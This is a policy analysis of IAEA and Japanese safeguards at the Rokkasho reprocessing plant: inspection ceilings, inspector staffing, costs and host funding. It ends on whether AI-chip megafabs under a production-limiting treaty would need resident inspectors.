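Ehinger and Johnson do not give the IAEA's shift numbers or person-days at Rokkasho during the tests of 2006 to 2008, but the agency's workload just before the tests gives a sense of scale. It used 9,133 person-days worldwide in 2005, about a fifth of them (some 1,800) in Japan, according to ATOMICA. In August 2006 it had 20 inspectors at its regional office in Tokyo. Even if those 20 had done all the inspections in Japan, they would have averaged only about 90 days each at the plants.

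ATOMICA predicted a considerable increase in inspection work when Rokkasho opened. A single round-the-clock post would have added 1,095 person-days, or 60 per cent of the IAEA's total inspection work in Japan in 2005.

### The legal ceiling

An inspectorate cannot send as many people as it likes. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, sets a maximum for routine inspection in its paragraph 80, and article 80 of Japan's agreement follows it. For a plant that handles plutonium, other than a reactor or a sealed store, the maximum is:

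person-days a year = 30 × √E

Here E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. For plutonium, an effective kilogram is a kilogram. Uranium counts for much less per kilogram. At an enrichment of 1 per cent, the roughly 800 tonnes that Rokkasho would recover in a year would add only about 80 effective kilograms. Throughput means what the plant would send out in a year at its nominal capacity, so the maximum doesn't fall when the plant runs slowly or stops.

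With 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, the square root is about 89.4 and the ceiling is about 2,680 person-days. That is enough to staff nearly two and a half round-the-clock posts, and almost 50% more person-days than the IAEA used in all of Japan in 2005.

If the agency kept two inspectors on every shift all year, it would use 2,190 person-days and have about 490 left. That would allow nearly 14 person-days for each of the 36 inventory checks, which take place every ten days, but leave none for the annual stocktaking. Planned shutdowns would reduce the number of person-days needed. The American plant at Barnwell was designed to run for 200 to 250 days a year. Keeping one inspector on every shift for 250 days takes 750 person-days, compared with 1,095 for a full year.

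The table applies the same formula to the three plants, using throughput alone.

| Plant | Plutonium a year | Ceiling in person-days | Round-the-clock posts | Person-days per significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 300 kg | 520 | 0.5 | 13.9 |
| Tokai | about 1,000 kg | 949 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| Rokkasho | 8,000 kg | 2,683 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Because of the square root, a plant ten times as large is allowed only about three times as much inspection. This is partly reasonable, because measuring a large tank takes no longer than measuring a small one, and one camera can cover a store whether it is full or half empty. But the share of the material that could go missing without setting off an alarm does not shrink as the plant grows. Rokkasho separates 27 times as much plutonium as Karlsruhe did, so the formula lets the IAEA spend only a fifth as many person-days on each bomb's worth.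 Ten plants that each separated 800 kilograms would have a combined ceiling of about 8,500 person-days, more than three times that of one plant with the same total output.

The formula provides enough person-days to keep one inspector at a plant around the clock only if the plant's output is at least about 1,330 kilograms, more than either of the older plants produced. On these figures, Tokai could have had continuous inspection for about 316 days a year, but with no extra inspectors for inventories. At Karlsruhe, the agency partly used on-call inspectors, who take up fewer person-days than a constant presence if they are seldom called in. The agreement also sets the ceiling for a plant of this kind at no less than 450 person-days.

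### Why the ceiling may be higher

The figure of 2,680 person-days is based on the assumption that throughput exceeds inventory, which is not true of Rokkasho at present. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan's reprocessing facilities held 30,651 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 2025. Most of this must be in spent fuel that the plants have not yet reprocessed. Rokkasho's ponds can hold 3,000 tonnes of fuel, which would contain about 30 tonnes of plutonium at the regulator's figure of 1 per cent plutonium content.

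JNFL included the ponds in the first of the plant's five accounting areas. If their plutonium therefore counts towards the plant's inventory, E could be as high as about 30,000, and the ceiling would be roughly 5,200 person-days, or almost five round-the-clock posts. If the parties treated the ponds as a separate facility, the lower figure would be closer to the actual ceiling. The fuel in the ponds consists of countable assemblies and does not by itself need nearly that much inspection, so including it would legally allow the IAEA to spend more effort on the process area.

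Both figures are upper limits. The detailed rules for each plant include an agreed estimate of the inspection it needs, which is usually lower, according to ATOMICA. Under the IAEA agreement, this estimate depends on whether the material is in bulk or in countable items, how quickly and accurately the state reports, and how independent the operator is from the state's own inspectors. The IAEA must also consider Japan's own inspections. As long as Japan keeps its side of these arrangements, the agreed estimate becomes the working maximum.

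The IAEA can exceed the ceiling on routine inspections in an emergency. If Japan reports an unusual loss, or if the IAEA finds that it cannot do its job with the information it has, the IAEA can seek a special inspection after consulting Japan. Japan and the IAEA can also agree to change the figures in article 80 if the IAEA's board considers the change reasonable. Japan can ask for talks if it thinks the IAEA is concentrating too much effort on particular plants.

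### Where Japan's inspectors spent their time in 2025

Japan publishes the person-days worked by its own inspectors every year. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, they worked 1,954 person-days in 2025, including 717 (37 per cent) at three reprocessing facilities. None of the three was in commercial operation. Rokkasho was still under construction, and the plant at Tokai was being dismantled. The contractor supplied 711 of the 717 person-days, and government inspectors supplied the other six.

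| Type of facility | Facilities inspected | Person-days in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing | 3 | 717 |
| Research and other users | 44 | 608 |
| Nuclear fuel fabrication | 6 | 336 |
| Power reactors | 55 | 183 |
| Research reactors | 15 | 80 |
| All others | 4 | 30 |

A reprocessing facility received an average of 239 person-days of inspection, compared with just over three for a power reactor, even though Japan's power reactors together held 173 tonnes of plutonium, more than five times as much as the reprocessing facilities. Reactors need less inspection because their plutonium is in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count and watch with cameras. At the reprocessing plants, some of the plutonium has already been separated, and inspectors have to look after instruments and samples even when no fuel is moving.

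Changes to inspections elsewhere also explain part of the contrast. In the 2000s the IAEA began combining its older inspections with wider powers to look for undeclared activity. This let it relax the detection goal for spent fuel from three months to twelve and visit power stations less often. ATOMICA forecast little such reduction at reprocessing plants. As other plants need fewer visits, a reprocessing plant takes up a larger share of the total even if its own inspections stay the same.

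These figures cannot show how many days the IAEA spent at Rokkasho, because the two inspectorates need not send the same number of people, even though they normally visit at the same time and the IAEA is to work by observing Japan's inspectors wherever the agreement considers that enough. The published total also combines Rokkasho with Tokai. Even if all 717 person-days had been spent at Rokkasho, they would have covered only about two-thirds of one round-the-clock post, so Japan's inspectors did not keep a continuous watch there in 2025.

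The total also fell, from 810 in 2023 to 724 in 2024, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. An operating plant would need much more, but an inspectorate that budgeted nothing for a plant before it opened would be badly short of staff.

### What inspectors add to the instruments

Because Rokkasho is remote, unattended equipment saves inspectors travel as well as time at the plant. An inspector based in Vienna may travel for two days or more to do a task that may take an hour. Inspectors who live nearby avoid this, but the IAEA then has to persuade enough qualified people to live in rural northern Japan and work nights. Each unattended instrument reduces the number of inspectors the agency has to recruit.

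Reviewing the recordings offsets part of the saving. Ehinger and Johnson found that reviewing the camera images took a lot of inspectors' time even with improved software. If each of the 70 or so cameras took a picture every five minutes, they would produce about 20,000 pictures a day. An inspector who looked at each for one second would need five and a half hours a day, or some 250 person-days a year, which is nearly a quarter of a permanent post. Software that discards pictures in which nothing has moved would greatly reduce this work, but someone would still have to explain the remaining pictures.

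Instrument readings also need interpretation by people who know the plant. At Tokai, inspectors judged much of the early tank data by comparing graphs with what they knew of the plant. The software for frequent material balances was hard to use, and its results needed regular interpretation and follow-up. A tank level that falls more slowly than usual might mean a blocked pipe, a change of procedure or a diversion, and someone who has watched the same tank empty many times is much more likely to recognize which.

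Despite the money spent on equipment, Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the most valuable resource at Rokkasho was the observations of knowledgeable, well-trained inspectors inside the plant. Neither was a neutral judge of safeguards work, but their earlier examples support the point. At Karlsruhe, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples of dissolved fuel before analysing them. The filter removed small particles of undissolved fuel, so the analysis missed any plutonium in them. The particles then passed into the process and ended up in the waste, adding to the material unaccounted for. Even a perfectly accurate instrument would have given the wrong answer for such a sample, because the laboratory staff had already filtered it.

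Karlsruhe was small enough for inspectors to learn their way around and recognise which activities were routine. This is much harder at Rokkasho, with its many buildings and hundreds of tanks. Inspectors therefore need longer training at a larger plant, although the square-root formula allows less inspection time per kilogram of plutonium.

Living near the plant also makes surprise inspections easier. For a routine inspection of a plutonium plant, the IAEA normally has to give Japan at least 24 hours' notice and the inspectors' names. It may carry out some inspections unannounced, but if the inspectors are coming from abroad, it must tell Japan in advance when and where they will arrive. Inspectors already in the country have no arrival to report. On routine inspections, they may still visit only agreed points in the plant and consult only the required records.

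### The risks of a resident team

When inspectors leave a resident team, they take with them the knowledge that made them useful, and the IAEA's staff turns over continually. Replacing an inspector takes time as well as training, because the agency has to propose each inspector to Japan, which has 30 days to accept or refuse. The agency therefore needs more approved inspectors than posts, or one resignation could leave a shift empty for weeks.

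Good records can preserve part of what departing inspectors know. If an inspector writes down why a tank behaved oddly and what the operator said, a successor can check whether the same explanation still makes sense. An overlap between the two inspectors would pass on more, but the inspectorate would need two people in the same post during that time.

Familiarity with the operator is a different risk. An inspector who works beside the same people for years, and perhaps lives in the same small town, may become slower to question their explanations. Resident inspectors also depend on the operator's goodwill, because the agreement forbids them to run any equipment or give orders to the plant's staff, so they have to ask even to have a valve opened. Ehinger and Johnson report no case in which such closeness affected an inspector's judgement at Rokkasho or Tokai, though an inspectorate would find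 this kind of failure hard to notice.

At West Valley in New York State, the US Atomic Energy Commission had its own resident inspector, whose role was less clear than it should have been. The commission owned much of the fuel, so its inspector was there as much to watch over a contract as to enforce the safeguards rules. The two roles had mostly the same aims, since a customer also wants to know where its plutonium went. An inspector whose employer wanted the plant to keep running would have a stronger reason to overlook a problem.

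Moving inspectors to another plant every few years would limit familiarity but increase turnover. An inspectorate can partly avoid this tradeoff by keeping resident inspectors long enough to learn the plant and having others evaluate their results. Occasional visits by inspectors with no ties to the site would provide another check. Familiarity can also help. At Karlsruhe, open access to files saved work for both the operator and the inspectors, and that access probably depended on some mutual trust.

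Idle periods are the staffing risk that Rokkasho illustrates most clearly. In 2006 JNFL expected to start commercial operation in August 2007. If an inspectorate had recruited for full operation on that schedule, it would have paid inspectors for nearly two decades with no running process to inspect. Covering shifts only during campaigns, as at Tokai, avoids this, but the inspectors must have other work between campaigns and be available when the plant restarts.

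The IAEA also cannot add inspectors gradually as production rises, because it will need nearly a full team on each shift from the first day. JNFL plans to treat 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027, less than a tenth of a full year's capacity. If the plant runs for 120 days, with three shifts a day, each round-the-clock post will take 360 person-days whether the plant treats 70 tonnes or 280.

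By then, nearly twenty years will have passed since most of the test runs. Many of the inspectors who saw Rokkasho working are likely to have changed jobs or retired, and their successors will have trained on simulations, old data and an idle plant. They will be least familiar with normal operation when the operator is also relearning it and unusual readings are most likely to have innocent causes.

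## Dividing the bill and finding the plant's share of the agency's budget

No public total appears to exist for the cost of safeguards at Rokkasho. The IAEA's budgets show what it set aside for the project in the early 2000s, but they combine spending on the plant's instruments with spending on instruments for every other country. The Japanese government and JNFL seem not to have published their shares. The known figures still allow rough limits to be put on the unpublished costs.

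### Who paid for what

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, each side pays for its own duties. The agency must reimburse the state or an operator for extraordinary expenses caused by its requests, but only if it agreed to do so in advance. The operator has to measure its plutonium and keep accurate accounts, which is very expensive at a plant like Rokkasho.

Ehinger and Johnson report that the IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL shared the project's funding, and they conclude that the operator has to carry the largest burden. They give no sums, but they list the ways inspectors' requirements cost an operator money. The operator may have to change its process design, install equipment, alter its testing and calibration procedures, and accept disruption to its schedule. JNFL did all of these. It also built scale models of parts of the process and altered the input tank at the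 IAEA's request.

It is hard to say how much of this was a safeguards cost. JNFL would have calibrated its tanks even without inspectors, because it has to run the process safely and tell the power companies what it recovered from their fuel. The inspectors' requirements made some of that work slower and more exacting, but the extra cost would not be listed separately on any invoice. This may be one reason there is no published figure for the operator's share.

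The Japanese government paid for much of the LASCAR forum and, through the Nuclear Material Control Center, for Japan's part in the on-site laboratory. Japan, the United States, France, Germany and Britain lent the project experts at no cost to the IAEA. Much of the development work, and some of the finished systems, came through Member State Support Programmes, under which governments pay their own laboratories to work on the agency's problems. In 2006 there were 17 national programmes and one run by the European Union, according to the IAEA. The agency's budget for Rokkasho therefore understates the work that went into the project.

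JNFL's customers eventually pay at least part of its share of the bill. According to *Rokkasho Redux*, an article from the Asian nuclear disarmament network APLN, power companies pay a yearly reprocessing fee based on the spent fuel they produce, whether or not the plant operates, and recover the money from electricity users. The article makes this point about the cost of delays, but a company that can pass on one kind of cost can probably pass on another. JNFL may therefore have had less reason to resist the inspectors' requests than a company selling in a competitive market.

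### What the IAEA budgeted

From 2002 to 2005, the IAEA's budget had a separate line for developing and introducing safeguards at Rokkasho. Several of the agency's departments shared this line, and the table adds up their amounts. The figures for 2002–2003 and 2004–2005 are planned spending from the regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory contributions.

| Year | Rokkasho project | All safeguards | Rokkasho's share |
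|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $2.63 million | $86.1 million | 3.1% |
| 2003 | $2.99 million | $88.3 million | 3.4% |
| 2004 | $5.13 million | $101.3 million | 5.1% |
| 2005 | $5.14 million | $107.7 million | 4.8% |

The shares are more reliable than the dollar amounts. The IAEA spent mostly in euros but converted its 2004 and 2005 budgets into dollars at a fixed rate of 0.9229 euro to the dollar, according to *The Agency's Budget Update for 2005* (IAEA, 2004). At that rate, the 2005 figure for Rokkasho was about €4.7 million.

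This was a large sum for the IAEA to spend on one plant. In 2004 Rokkasho was the biggest project in the development and support half of the safeguards programme, and received nearly 15 per cent of that half's money. In 2005 the agency planned to spend six times as much on Rokkasho as on safeguards at Chernobyl, which also needed a specially designed system.

Most of the money probably went on staff. The project team had about 35 members in its final stage, so $5.1 million would come to roughly $147,000 each, a plausible cost for employing an international official. This is only a rough check, because governments lent some of the experts free of charge and some members may also have worked on other things. But it suggests that the project line had little money left for dozens of specially built instruments. The IAEA budgeted for safeguards equipment under a separate heading, which was not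 broken down by plant.

The project office opened in 1991, eleven years before the table begins. If none of those years cost more than 2002, they cost at most $29 million in total. Adding the $15.9 million for 2002 to 2005 gives a total of between $16 million and $45 million, excluding equipment and without adjusting for inflation. The true figure is probably well below the upper limit, because the office presumably grew as the plant neared completion.

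Rokkasho's separate budget line ended in 2006, when the plant began its tests with spent fuel. The IAEA expected inspections there to be "resource intensive" that year, but it moved their cost into the much larger general budget for countries with both a full safeguards agreement and wider inspection rights, where it has remained since.

### The 2026 budget and J-MOX

The IAEA's operational regular budget for 2026 is €436.1 million, of which €171.4 million, or 39 per cent, is for nuclear verification (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). The table groups the verification budget by purpose.

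| Purpose | 2026 budget |
|---|---|
| Three divisions that carry out inspections | €68.6 million |
| Instruments | €25.0 million |
| Computer systems | €18.2 million |
| Management and shared services | €18.0 million |
| Information analysis | €14.4 million |
| Laboratory analysis | €12.6 million |
| Planning and inspection methods | €9.5 million |
| Special projects and other verification | €5.1 million |

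The inspection divisions receive 40 per cent of the money. Division A, which ran the Rokkasho project in the 2000s, has €19.6 million for all the countries it covers.

The budget is the same in nominal terms as in 2025. Under the agency's formula, it would have grown by 3.8 per cent to cover rising prices, including about €6.5 million more for verification, but member states declined to pay the increase. Another €40.2 million of verification work planned for 2026 has no regular funding, and the IAEA hopes governments will pay for it voluntarily.

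Capital funding is even scarcer. The agency wants to spend €12.1 million on major verification equipment and projects in 2026, but the regular budget covers only €1.0 million of this, all of it for J-MOX.

| J-MOX safeguards capital | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | €3.4 million | €2.25 million | €0.75 million | €6.4 million |
| From the regular budget | €1.0 million | €1.03 million | not yet set | – |

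The gap for 2026 and 2027 together is €3.6 million. J-MOX also received €1.4 million of regular capital in 2025. The agency had earlier budgeted $0.16 million for the project in 2004 and $1.16 million in 2005.

The IAEA expects to need €7.1 million over ten years to develop safeguards for the underground stores where Finland and Sweden plan to bury their spent fuel. It needs almost as much for J-MOX in three years, although it has been working on that project for two decades and shares the cost with Japan.

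The shortfall matters less if J-MOX is late again. The IAEA budgeted for the plant to be finished around the end of 2027 or soon after, and wants to install much of the equipment before then. JNFL does not plan to make fuel until fiscal year 2030, so some purchases could wait, though the plant's custom instruments take a long time to design and test.

The capital plan runs to 2035 and has no separate line for the reprocessing plant, even though the plant's oldest instruments will need replacing before it reaches full capacity. The money to replace them could come from a general fund for replacing the agency's safeguards equipment, which covers cameras, radiation detectors, computers and laboratory instruments. That fund needs €93.2 million over ten years, including €13.8 million in 2026 and 2027, and has no regular funding for those two years. Unless that changes, the IAEA will have to ask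 Japan or other governments to help replace equipment at Rokkasho as well as to finish equipping J-MOX.

### Estimating the cost of the instruments

The IAEA's share of the equipment cost at Rokkasho can be estimated from its worldwide spending. The agency budgeted about $36.1 million for safeguards equipment in all countries from 2002 to 2005. A special appropriation in 2002 added $1.85 million for equipment (IAEA 2003), bringing the total to about $38 million.

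Japan accounted for roughly a quarter of the agency's inspection work in those years. If equipment spending was divided the same way, Japan would have received about $9.5 million. Rokkasho was the only one of Japan's plants that needed new instruments on a large scale, so $9.5 million is a reasonable low estimate for Rokkasho alone. A generous high estimate is half the worldwide total, or $19 million, because the agency had to keep its instruments working everywhere else with the other half.

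J-MOX provides a rough check. The IAEA's capital budget for that plant from 2025 to 2028 is about €7.8 million, and the plant will have more than 20 unattended measuring systems, so each costs at most €0.39 million. At that price, Rokkasho's 50 or so systems would cost €19 million, which is close to the high estimate. The match is partly luck, because the J-MOX figure leaves out earlier purchases and Rokkasho's instruments are about twenty years old, but it suggests that the estimate is about the right size.

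The full cost, including what Japan and JNFL paid, is much less certain. If JNFL paid more for equipment than anyone else, including the IAEA, the total was at least twice the IAEA's share, or about $20 million using the low estimate of that share. There is no comparable way to calculate a maximum. If the IAEA's share was $19 million and only a tenth of the total, the whole system would have cost $190 million. The range of $20 million to $190 million covers equipment, software and installation, but not the laboratory building or the inspectors' pay.

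The Nuclear Material Control Center has reported a budget of $30 million a year, which is the best available clue to the laboratory's cost. Analysts make up a quarter of the center's staff. If costs were proportional to staff numbers, its two laboratories would cost $7.5 million a year, and an even split would put Rokkasho's share at $3.75 million. The true figure could be higher because laboratories need expensive equipment.

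The IAEA seems to have paid much less than this. Its own laboratories' part of the Rokkasho project was $225,000 in 2004 and $232,000 in 2005, the year the on-site laboratory began joint operation. The agency may have recorded some of its spending on the on-site laboratory under other headings, such as equipment, but the figures still fit the view that Japan paid most of the cost.

### Rokkasho's share, measured three ways

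Rokkasho took about 5 per cent of the safeguards programme's money in 2004 and 2005. That paid for preparing to inspect the plant, and inspecting it in full operation could cost quite a different amount.

Person-days measure the inspection work better. The agency used 9,133 person-days of inspection worldwide in 2005. Keeping one inspector on duty at Rokkasho at all hours would add 1,095, or 11 per cent of the new total. The legal ceiling, based on the plant's yearly output, is about 2,680 person-days, and using all of it would bring the plant's share to 23 per cent.

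J-MOX can serve as a guide to capital costs. It accounts for 28 per cent of the capital that the IAEA wants for verification in 2026, 21 per cent over the three years to 2028 and only 6 per cent over the ten years to 2035. A plant with two and a half times as many measuring systems, at the same cost per system, would need €16 million over the three years to 2028 instead of €6.4 million. It would then account for about 40 per cent of all verification capital for the period.

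| Measure | Basis | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Rokkasho project in the 2004 and 2005 safeguards budgets | about 5% |
| Person-days | Between one round-the-clock post and the legal ceiling | 11–23% |
| Capital | A set of instruments the size of Rokkasho's, bought in 2026–2028 | about 40% |

The person-day share is higher than the money share mainly because most of the safeguards budget does not pay for inspections in the field. In 2005 the agency budgeted $43.6 million for verification in individual countries, about 40 per cent of the programme. The rest went to things like equipment, computers, laboratories, planning and training. An extra inspector at Rokkasho adds to verification spending but only slightly to most of these other costs. The capital share is high because an inspectorate buys most of a plant's instruments within a few years and then uses them for decades.

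Dividing the $43.6 million by 9,133 person-days gives about $4,800 per person-day, including travel, preparation and follow-up. On that basis, the annual cost of inspecting Rokkasho in 2005 would have been:

one round-the-clock post = 1,095 × $4,777 ≈ $5.2 million

the legal ceiling = 2,683 × $4,777 ≈ $12.8 million

These amounts would have been 4.6 and 10.6 per cent of a safeguards budget enlarged to pay for them. The IAEA has €150.1 million for implementing safeguards in 2026. The same percentages of that sum would be about €7 million and €16 million, or 4 and 9 per cent of the whole verification budget. The estimate may be too high for a resident team, which travels less than other inspectors, but it leaves out instrument repairs, laboratory analysis and the agency's additional work in Vienna.

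With no growth in the budget, the agency would have to find this money elsewhere. One round-the-clock post would cost about as much as the price adjustment that member states refused. Inspection up to the legal ceiling would take more than four-fifths of Division A's current budget.

Japan was the subject of an estimated 20 to 30 per cent of the IAEA's inspection activities, according to Arms Control Today's *Japan's Plutonium Reprocessing Dilemma*, an article from the mid-2000s. The article took the estimate from a February 2003 newsletter of the Japanese power companies' federation, published before Rokkasho's tests began. The federation had an interest in showing how closely inspectors watched the country. The lower end agrees with the 2005 figures, when about a fifth of all person-days went to Japan. The estimate covers every reactor, fuel factory and laboratory in the country, so it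 is not Rokkasho's share. If the rest of the agency's work had stayed the same, a round-the-clock post at Rokkasho would have raised Japan's share to about 28 per cent, and inspection at the legal ceiling would have raised it to 38 per cent.

Japan also spends heavily on its own inspections. The Nuclear Material Control Center's budget of $30 million is about a sixth of what the IAEA spends on verification worldwide, at the exchange rate of one euro to the dollar used in the agency's 2026 budget. The Center's budget covers the whole country, so it doesn't measure Rokkasho's cost. But it shows that a state with a large nuclear industry may have to spend a lot on its own system, in addition to what the international inspectorate spends there.

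### Small beside the cost of the plant

Rokkasho's safeguards are expensive for the IAEA but cheap compared with the plant. By the time the agency was installing its equipment, the plant's estimated construction cost had more than tripled to about $20 billion, according to Arms Control Today. The instruments, at $20 million to $190 million, would have been 0.1 to 1 per cent of that.

A deliberately high estimate for the plant's whole life gives a similar answer. If the IAEA inspected up to the legal ceiling every year, at $16 million a year, and the Nuclear Material Control Center spent its entire annual budget of $30 million at Rokkasho, safeguards would cost about $2 billion over forty years, including $190 million for the original instruments. That is about 2 per cent of the whole project's cost, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials gives as an estimated $104 billion. Replacement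 instruments and JNFL's own accounting staff would add to the safeguards cost, but most of the Center's budget would in reality be spent elsewhere.

The operator could pay the largest share because the project's costs are so much larger than the IAEA's safeguards budget. Even half of that annual budget would be hard to notice in the project's accounts. The reprocessing organisation that oversees the project's costs gave several reasons for their latest rise, including maintaining the plant during a delay of more than two years and complying with new safety rules, but safeguards were not among them.

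Fairness is another argument for making the operator pay. Rokkasho serves Japanese power companies, while the IAEA's regular budget comes from 180 member states, many of which have no nuclear power. In 2004 and 2005 those states, Japan among them, paid about $10 million to prepare for inspections at a plant that still has not opened. Money the agency spends there is also unavailable for countries where the risk of a secret weapons programme may be greater.

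### Does the host's money compromise the inspectors?

The case for accepting Japanese money is that the IAEA could hardly have built the system without it. If the instruments cost $190 million, buying them all over four years would have taken more than two-fifths of the agency's safeguards budget each year. The case is weaker if they cost only $20 million, because the agency would have needed about $5 million more a year, roughly what it was already spending on the project, and member states could have afforded that if they had wanted to. The true cost is unknown, so host funding may have been a convenience as much as a necessity.

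An inspectorate that relies on the inspected state for money may lose some of its independence, even if nobody asks it for a favour. Staff who need the host's agreement for next year's equipment may avoid raising a difficult question this year. Rokkasho gives some grounds for concern. According to Ehinger and Johnson, Japan's strong national authority actively influences "all aspects of the design and application of the safeguards approach". JNFL had one of its people working with the IAEA's team in Vienna, and Japan's inspectors share nearly all the instruments with the IAEA.

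The best evidence that the IAEA could still challenge Japan is how it responded when it found problems. Japan had paid for much of the early planning, and JNFL was bearing the largest share of the costs, but the agency still insisted on the expensive repair to the input tank. It had also pressed for the recovery of the stuck powder at the Tokai fuel factory. An inspectorate too dependent to challenge its host would probably have let at least one of these problems pass. At Tokai, though, the operator gave way only after the dispute became public.

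Japan also had a strong interest in safeguards that other governments would trust. In the mid-2000s, the American president and the head of the IAEA both called for limits on new reprocessing plants, and some critics wanted Japan to give up Rokkasho. Japanese officials responded by citing Japan's long record of openness. A system that looked as if Japan had bought a favourable verdict would have undermined that response.

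This interest protects the inspectorate only if the host is honest. A state that secretly wanted weapons would have just as much reason to pay for impressive-looking safeguards, and more reason to influence where the instruments went. Iran's foreign minister argued in 2005 that advanced countries should not keep peaceful nuclear technology to themselves, and according to Arms Control Today, Iran used Japan's example to support its case. If Iran had offered to pay for most of the inspection system at a large reprocessing plant, other governments would surely have asked for more control over how the IAEA spent the money.

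The IAEA could not realistically refuse all voluntary money, because it relies on it everywhere. Voluntary contributions made up 18 per cent of its safeguards spending in 2002 (IAEA, 2003), 14 per cent in 2004 and 8 per cent in 2006. Contributions from many governments are less of a risk than money from the government under inspection, because no single donor can stop the work. However, Japan has the strongest reason to fill the €3.6 million gap at J-MOX, because it may be unable to open the plant on time without the instruments.

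A host's leverage also depends on what it pays for. It can reduce or delay annual payments whenever it is displeased, but once it has paid for a camera and the IAEA has tested and sealed it, the host cannot easily use that payment as leverage. The IAEA pays its own inspectors from its regular budget, so the people judging Japan's declarations do not depend on Japan for their salaries, apart from any experts Japan has lent. The agency could reduce the remaining risk by asking a host to pay several years' costs in advance into an account the agency controls.

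The laboratory is the part of the arrangement most exposed to Japanese budget cuts, because it needs money and analysts every year and Japan supplies much of both through the Nuclear Material Control Center. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the Center is the country's only technical support organisation for safeguards, so the IAEA could not simply hire another Japanese body if the government cut the Center's budget. The IAEA would have to send more of its own analysts, at its own expense, or rely on JNFL's laboratory.

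## Testing whether a megafab needs the resident model

Inspectors can count wafers, so periodic visits should be enough at a megafab unless wafers leave the site or become impossible to identify between visits. Whether that happens depends on how large the factories are and how fast they could make a worrying number of chips.

### How large the largest fabs are

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, has six megafabs, which it calls gigafabs. TSMC puts their combined capacity in 2025 at more than 13 million wafers, an average of about 180,000 a month per fab. Many of those wafers carry older kinds of chip. The whole company can process more than 17 million wafers a year, according to TSMC's *Fab Capacity*. TSMC's two newest generations of chip, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre, would take up about a fifth of that capacity at the production rates expected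 for the end of 2026.

TSMC's main site for 3-nanometre chips is Fab 18 at Tainan, in southern Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists eight production units there, called phases, half for 3-nanometre chips and half for the older 5-nanometre generation. TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). In August it was on course for 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). Both figures come from unnamed industry sources.

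| Site | Main product | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Tainan | 3-nanometre processors | up to 180,000, including any made elsewhere |
| TSMC Fabs 20 and 22, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2-nanometre processors | 90,000–100,000 together by the end of 2026 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2-nanometre processors | about 50,000 planned |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | processors of a similar generation | about 40,000 |

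The Texas plant is due to reach full production in 2027, according to *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* in Tom's Hardware. TSMC is growing faster and plans to raise its 2-nanometre capacity by 70 per cent a year through 2028, so an inspectorate sized for the fabs of 2026 would soon be too small.

Memory factories matter as well, because AI accelerators, the processor packages that train or run AI models, need stacks of very fast memory. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make these stacks, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Samsung's largest production base is in Pyeongtaek, South Korea. The company reportedly planned to make 200,000 wafers a month of its newest memory by the end of 2026, about a third of its memory output, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 200K 1c DRAM Wafers/Month by 2026* (2025).

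### How many scanners there are

ASML's sales records are the natural starting point for a world inventory of EUV scanners. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 48 EUV systems sold in 2025 and 44 in 2024. The company aims to deliver at least 60 of its standard model in 2026 and around 80 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Behind TSMC’s High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026). A standard scanner costs about $200 million, and a newer model that prints finer patterns costs about twice as much.

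The number now in use is less certain. Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* puts it at roughly 280. Adding up deliveries gives a higher figure. AnandTech's *TSMC* expected the total to reach about 90 by the end of 2020. If ASML then delivered its usual 40 to 50 a year until 2023, the total at the end of 2025 would be:

90 + (3 × 40 to 50) + 44 + 48 = 302 to 332

Another 60 machines in 2026 would bring the total to about 360 to 390. Some are in research centres and some may have been retired, which could explain part of the gap.

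Five companies, TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Intel and Micron, own nearly all EUV machines, probably at fewer than twenty sites. TSMC had 56 per cent in 2023, but its share may be falling. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an analysts' estimate that gives TSMC 38 of the 88 EUV machines expected in 2027, or 43 per cent.

The chipmakers do not appear to publish scanner counts for each site, but the number a site needs can be estimated from its output:

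scanners = wafers a month × EUV passes per wafer ÷ passes per scanner a month

ASML's current standard model can print 220 wafers an hour. If it is busy 70 per cent of the time, it makes about 112,000 passes a month. Assuming each wafer needs 20 passes, a site starting 100,000 wafers a month would need 18 scanners, and 3-nanometre lines starting 180,000 would need 32. With the previous model, which prints 160 wafers an hour, they would need 24 and 44.

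These are probably underestimates, because scanners slow down on layers that need more light. TSMC's 56 per cent share of the world total would have been roughly 170 to 185 scanners at the end of 2025. If two-thirds of them were at Fab 18, that site would have had about 120. A range of 30 to 120 is too wide for planning an inspection, but an inspectorate could narrow it quickly by asking ASML where it delivered the machines.

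A treaty that covered only fabs with EUV scanners would leave out the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. It has had no access to ASML's EUV scanners, but makes advanced chips by printing the same layer several times with older machines.

### What an inspector would check

Suppose a treaty let a country make AI chips up to a declared number. An inspector would want to verify that the scanners are where the operator says they are, that wafer starts match the declaration, and that nobody makes or removes undeclared AI chips. For each task, the table answers the four questions that determine whether a site needs resident inspectors.

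| Question | Scanners | Wafer starts | Undeclared AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do inspectors count or measure? | Count | Count | Count, once they have identified the design |
| How much is dangerous? | One machine, if a secret fab is ready for it | About a day and a half of output | The same |
| How long do inspectors have? | Many months | About three months | Perhaps weeks after the wafers leave |
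| Does misuse show from outside? | Partly, in ASML's records | Partly, in wafer purchases | Hardly at all |

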